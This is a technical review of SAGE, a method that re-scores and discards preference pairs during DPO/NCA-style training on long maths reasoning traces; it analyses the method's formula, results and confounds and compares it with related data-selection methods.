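A pair's value to training changes as the model learns, but its quality gap or judge's score stays the same. SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency) re-scores pairs during training and discards those with the lowest scores. *Not All Preferences Are Created Equal* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the paper now called *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, introduced the method. SAGE is the most direct challenge to the assumption that all preference pairs are equally useful for long traces.

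### Gradient utility

For a pair with margin m, let p = σ(m) be the model's confidence in the correct order. The loss −log σ(m) has a slope of −(1 − p) and a curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, of p(1 − p). Newton's method, a standard optimisation technique, uses both to estimate how far one step could lower a loss. The estimate is half the squared slope divided by the curvature. Gradient utility drops the half and adds a small constant ε, which keeps the denominator away from zero:

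utility = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

Wu and colleagues favour pairs with large gradients and low curvature, because where curvature is high, a small change in the model changes the gradient a lot. Curvature is highest at p = 0.5, where the model favours neither response. Pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order therefore have the highest utility.

SAGE trains with NCA, which scores each response in a pair separately, so it also applies the formula to each response separately. The confidence is σ(r_w) for the chosen response and σ(−r_l) for the rejected one, where r is the implicit reward. To get the SAGE score, it adds the two utilities and divides the sum by the total number of tokens in the pair.

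### How SAGE selects pairs

Before training, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, rates how clearly the chosen trace beats the rejected one and how good the rejected trace is. These ratings divide the 4,134 pairs into 2,674 easy, 1,046 medium and 414 hard ones. Rating them all cost about $3, and people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the ratings.

SAGE then divides the pairs into non-overlapping pools. The first pool is 90% easy and 10% medium, and the mix shifts steadily to 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. The average across all the pools is 65% easy, 25% medium and 10% hard, almost exactly the mix in the dataset, so the pools change the order of the pairs without excluding any.

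Every 25 steps, SAGE takes a new pool of pairs and scores each one using forward passes of the current model. It then trains on the highest-scoring fraction of the pool, which falls from 100% at the start of training to 40% at the end.

If both schedules are linear, SAGE keeps about 70% of all pairs. Most hard pairs arrive when it is discarding the most, so unless they score above average for their pool, it keeps only 60% of them, compared with 74% of the easy ones.

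### Results

The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The random subset has as many pairs as SAGE keeps.

| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| 3B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| 7B | 55.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% |

Wu and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with five random seeds. SAGE averaged 37.3% and training on all pairs averaged 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. A paired test gave a p-value of about 0.008, so the gain at 1.5B is unlikely to be due to chance.

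The larger gain at 7B comes from a single run. Nearly three-quarters of it is due to two small competition sets, AIME and AMC, where SAGE solved two more problems out of 30 and three more out of 40. On the other six benchmarks, its average lead was 0.85 points. Some of the gain may also be recovery from supervised fine-tuning, which had lowered this model's score on Minerva, a set of 272 problems, from 37.1% to 28.3%. SAGE brought that score back up only to 33.1%.

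The two smaller models are an odd test of long reasoning because they had not learned to write long traces before they trained on pairs of them. Supervised fine-tuning on long traces made both models worse, so Wu and colleagues used the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

The two versions of the paper also differ on the baseline, which is called DPO in the first and NCA in the current one, with the same figures. If the baseline was NCA, the experiment compares selection with no selection under the same loss, but if it was DPO, SAGE changed the loss as well. The first version treats the difference between the losses as minor, stating that NCA reduces to the structure of DPO for a pair. But Chen and colleagues, who introduced NCA, derive DPO from a different loss, InfoNCA, and report that NCA does significantly better than DPO on maths and coding.

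The first version also prints NCA's formula with the model's own implicit rewards in place of the dataset rewards that Chen and colleagues use. As printed, the loss does not depend on the labels. Its gradient is zero at the reference model, so a model that starts training there would never change. The software presumably uses the correct formula.

### What the score measures

Without ε, gradient utility simplifies:

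(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p) / p = e^(−m)

This falls steadily as the margin rises, and so does the loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). For a single margin, gradient utility therefore ranks pairs exactly as the loss does. Adding ε does not change the order, because if q = 1 − p, the derivative of utility with respect to q has the sign of q² + 2qε, which is always positive. It does cap the utility of very wrong pairs at 1/ε. Wu and colleagues do not give a value for ε, so the table uses 0.1 as an example.

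| Margin | Squared gradient | Curvature | Utility, ε = 0 | Utility, ε = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

All five columns to the right of the margin depend on p alone. If g is the size of the slope, the curvature is g(1 − g), so a pair with almost no gradient cannot have high curvature. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe four regimes, in which the gradient and the curvature are each high or low, as if the two could vary independently. The score also ranks a pair at p = 0.5 above every pair that the model already has in the right order, so it does not single out undecided pairs for removal.

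Newton's estimate is also poor for the pairs that SAGE ranks highest. At a margin of −3, the estimated loss reduction from one step is about 10, but the loss is only 3.05. The estimated reduction exceeds the loss whenever p is below about 0.28.

The SAGE score's formula also doesn't match NCA, the loss that SAGE trains with. The formula assumes one logistic term per response, but NCA has two opposed terms for the chosen response, and their gradients cancel at a reward of 0.69. The next table compares the chosen response's part of the SAGE score with the squared gradient of the NCA loss divided by its curvature, both without ε.

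| Implicit reward of chosen response | SAGE | NCA's actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

Above 0.69, NCA pulls the reward back down, but SAGE tends to discard such pairs because it takes them to be learned.

If training starts at the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and every p is 0.5. Both utilities are then the same for every pair and only the token count differs, so the first ranking puts the shortest pairs first. This does no damage in the first pool, because SAGE keeps all of it, but length still affects the ranking in later pools. If a short pair's implicit rewards are still zero, a pair ten times as long ties with it only when both of the longer pair's implicit rewards are wrong by 2.3.

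### Evidence that utility changes and that curvature causes instability

Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed ranking would become outdated, and report that the rank correlation between pairs' utilities at early and late checkpoints was below 0.5. The formula itself would produce some of this change, because length largely determines the order early in training, when the implicit rewards are small, and the rewards have more influence later. Refreshing the pools every 25 steps worked best, but refreshing them less often was only slightly worse, so outdated scores did little harm in practice.

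To test the claim about stability, they measured curvature directly, estimating how sharply the loss curves along each pair's gradient at three checkpoints of a 1.5B run. They counted a training step as a spike if its gradient was more than twice the running median over 20 steps. Pairs in the top quarter for curvature coincided with spikes in 21% of the steps that used them, compared with 5% for the pairs that SAGE retained.

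This shows that SAGE avoids pairs associated with spikes, but not that its curvature term is the reason. Long traces also tend to produce large gradients, and dividing by length removes many of them. Each batch contains 16 pairs, so a spike counts against all 16, whichever one caused it.

SAGE's average gradient was smaller than the baseline's from early in training, which also suggests that SAGE favours short pairs. Short pairs would be expected to give smaller gradients, while replacing saturated pairs with confident errors should have made the average larger.

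### What could explain the gain

If gradient utility, computed from a single margin, ranks pairs in the same order as the loss, SAGE's benefit over choosing high-loss pairs must come from another part of the method or from chance. The current version includes a baseline close to high-loss selection, Dynamic Pair-Loss, which averaged 36.3% at 1.5B. SimPO, which changes the loss instead, reached 36.6%. SAGE scored higher than both, at 37.5%, but neither comparison shows which part of SAGE is responsible.

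Summing over the two responses can change the ranking. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 in one pair and −1 and −2 in another, so both pairs have a margin of 1. Without ε and before the division by length, their SAGE scores are 1.2 and 2.9. The second is higher because that pair's chosen response has become less probable. SAGE can therefore favour pairs with likelihood displacement, which a score based on the margin would not detect. But NCA's loss ranks these two pairs in the same order, at 1.20 and 1.53, so it could serve the same purpose without a new formula.

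Wu and colleagues divided by length to stop long traces from dominating the scores, but never tested SAGE without this step. The score still depends on length. Among pairs that the model is learning correctly, SAGE scores short ones much higher. For example, if every token's log-probability changes by 0.003 in the right direction, at β = 0.1, a pair with 1,000 tokens per response scores about 150 times as high as a pair with 10,000. If the changes are in the wrong direction, the long pair scores 1.5 times as high as the short one.

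Short pairs could be better for these models for reasons unrelated to gradient utility. The 1.5B and 3B models had not learned to write long traces, so shorter ones may have been closer to their own style. Length may also differ between the two sources of data. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that the chosen traces in its preference data came from DeepSeek-R1 and the rejected ones from its own fine-tuned model, with some rejected traces reaching 32,000 tokens or more. Wu and colleagues made the other 60% of their pairs with rejected traces from a 1.5B model. If those pairs are typically shorter, selecting short pairs also favours that source.

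The pools are a less likely explanation. In the first version's ablation, SAGE with pools but without the score did worse than training on all pairs on each of the four benchmarks shown. However, this table is hard to trust, because the results for SAGE without pools are identical to the untrained model's on all four benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, and one row differs between the two versions.

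In the same ablation, removing curvature from the score lowered performance by 1.0 to 2.9 points. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra. While implicit rewards are close to zero, the curvature term p(1 − p) is near its peak and almost constant, so removing it barely changes how the score ranks pairs. The ranking can change more once the rewards are large, but the ablation does not show whether they were.

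### Methods that discard the hardest pairs

Experiments on chat data support the opposite rule. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that overly difficult pairs harm a model by exceeding its capacity. Gao, Li and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits, averaged the losses for each pair and discarded the pairs with the highest averages.

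Their method, Selective DPO, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over DPO. On UltraFeedback it trained on only the easiest half of the pairs. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty did about as well as shuffling them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. This is another reason to doubt that SAGE's gain comes from its easy-to-hard pools.

SAGE's pools do not overlap, so on the first pass the model scores pairs it has not yet trained on, much as in Selective DPO. The two methods sort pairs by the same quantity, apart from length and the sum over two responses, but keep opposite ends of the list.

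Wrong labels are the obvious way to reconcile the conflicting results, since a good model has a high loss on a mislabelled pair. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, which did not help. But reversing them all could help only if most of those labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, reversing them all would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that most of the labels were wrong, but a minority could still be wrong and cause harm. Changing the learning rate did not remove the drop in performance either.

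Difficulty also depended on the model. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. By this argument, pairs should be especially likely to be too hard for a small model learning from the traces of a much stronger one, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2026) presents RAPPO, which removes fewer pairs. In each batch, RAPPO finds the pairs where the reference model does not give the chosen response a clearly higher probability than the rejected one, and discards the few with the highest current loss. In one comparison, 2.3% to 2.6% of outputs were toxic after training with RAPPO, compared with 6.3% after DPO. Discarding one, two, four or eight pairs from a batch of 32 gave reward scores of 1.66, 1.68, 1.68 and 1.64, compared with 1.55 for DPO.

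Zhu and colleagues call the discarded pairs ambiguous, a word Wu and colleagues use for pairs near p = 0.5. However, the highest-loss pairs in RAPPO are the ones that SAGE treats as valuable confident errors. As with FocalPO, differences in the data may explain the disagreement, since a confident error is more likely to come from a bad label in chat data than in maths data with a reliable verifier.

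RAPPO's first test compares whole-response probabilities, so it would also work badly on long traces. If each token lowers a trace's log-probability by 0.1 on average, a 12,000-token chosen trace is less probable than a 4,000-token rejected one by a factor of e^800. The test would mostly identify pairs whose chosen trace is longer.

### Measuring the effect on other pairs

Gradient utility estimates how much a pair's own loss could fall. It does not measure whether lowering that loss would help the model with anything else, and for a mislabelled pair, lowering it would not help.

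Influence functions address this by comparing a training pair with separate validation data. In the simple version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use, the influence of a pair is

influence = (average gradient on the validation pairs) · (gradient on this pair)

A small training step on the pair would also lower the validation loss if the value is positive, but would raise it if the value is negative, however large the pair's gradient is.

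Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 chat pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The lowest-influence third made the model worse at ranking new pairs. The highest-influence third helped at first, but later the loss on new pairs rose as the model widened a few margins while narrowing many others. The middle third worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the validation labels are subjective, so a pair can fit them too well.

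Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced this calculation with two measures that need only forward passes. One is the margin. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a second model trained on the validation data. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures. Scoring took five minutes, excluding the time needed to train the two models.

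Training on the selected 64% of pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to 87.1%. A random 64% gave 75.9%, and the discarded pairs alone gave 61.2%. The selected pairs also varied between models, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that a pair's value depends on the model.

However, it does not support their ranking. Pairs with larger margins tended to have more influence, with a correlation of up to 0.67, so confident errors were typically among the least helpful pairs. LossDiff-IRM discards them along with the pairs the model knows best. The method also often beat training on all the data when Zhang and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the validation labels. Much of its benefit may therefore come from dropping extreme pairs and not depend on an accurate estimate of influence.

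All these experiments used chat data. A verifier could provide more reliable validation labels for maths, and the highest-influence pairs might then be the best to keep.

### Favouring responses the model would write

Another reason to weight pairs differently is that some contain text the current model would hardly ever produce. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) imagine sampling two new responses from the current model and keeping them only if they match a pair in the dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to π(y_w | x) × π(y_l | x), so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a weight based on these probabilities. It keeps every pair and needs no extra model.

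The product of the token probabilities is far too small to use as a weight, so WPO uses the average probability per token. It also adjusts for how predictable the text is, so that responses the model generated itself all get similar weights. Across five seeds, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

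Averaging greatly changes the weights of long traces. If two 10,000-token traces have typical token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the first is e^572 times as probable as the second, but their averaged weights differ by only 6% before WPO's adjustment. One pair would dominate training if the weights used the true probabilities, whereas with the averages, most pairs count almost equally.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues against weighting responses by their probability under the current model alone, as WPO does. A proper correction divides that probability by the response's probability under the model that wrote it. WPO's weight is correct only if that model gave every response the same probability.

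When the reference model wrote the responses, the corrected weight for each one is e^(r/β), where r is its implicit reward. If a chosen response has become less probable, this correction lowers the pair's weight, whereas the response's contribution to the SAGE score rises. For r_w = −0.5 and β = 0.1, the correction multiplies the pair's weight by 0.007, because the model would now rarely write that response. In SAGE, the same response adds e^0.5, or 1.65, to the score before the division by length, compared with 1 at the start of training.

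Training should not necessarily stay close to what the model already writes. *Light-R1* describes extensive earlier use of pairs written entirely by the model being trained, but reports better results on difficult maths problems when a much stronger model wrote the chosen traces.

### What a fair test would need

A test of SAGE has to include the computation used to score pairs. If running a model forwards on a pair takes one unit of computation, running it backwards takes roughly two. Training on every pair therefore takes about three units per pair, while SAGE takes one unit to score each pair and about three more for each pair it keeps. It saves computation only if it keeps fewer than about two-thirds of the pairs, but its schedule keeps about 70% on average. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that training took about as long with selection as without it.

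The comparison should also tune the learning rate separately for each method. SAGE's batches have smaller and steadier gradients, so a rate that suits them may be too high for training on all pairs. Lowering the rate for the full dataset, or capping the size of each update, might prevent the spikes without discarding any pairs.

Experiments need several seeds at every model size, particularly when training is unstable. When random selection damaged Gemma-2B in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 15.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a collapse or no harm. They also found that win rates from a weak judge could exceed 90% for models that had lost more than ten points on general benchmarks, so a chat evaluation needs both win rates and general benchmarks.

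To find out why SAGE works, the test would need simpler rules that keep the same number of pairs:

| Rule for keeping pairs | What a comparison with SAGE would show |
|---|---|
| Highest NCA loss, divided by length | whether gradient utility adds anything to the loss |
| Shortest pairs | whether the gain comes from length |
| SAGE score without dividing by length | whether the score works without a preference for short pairs |
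| Random pairs with the same lengths and sources as SAGE's | whether the scores matter beyond length and source |
| Lowest loss | whether confident errors help or harm on maths |

Repeating the experiment with short solutions to the same problems would test the claim that selection matters more for long traces. It would also be useful to compare scoring pairs with SAGE against using the same amount of computation to generate new pairs. Wu and colleagues consider online training a separate stage and do not compare SAGE with it, but a developer with limited computation has to choose between the two.

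Testing seven methods (SAGE, training on all pairs, and the five rules in the table) with three learning rates and five seeds would take 105 runs for one model. Each of Wu and colleagues' runs took several hours on eight A800 GPUs.
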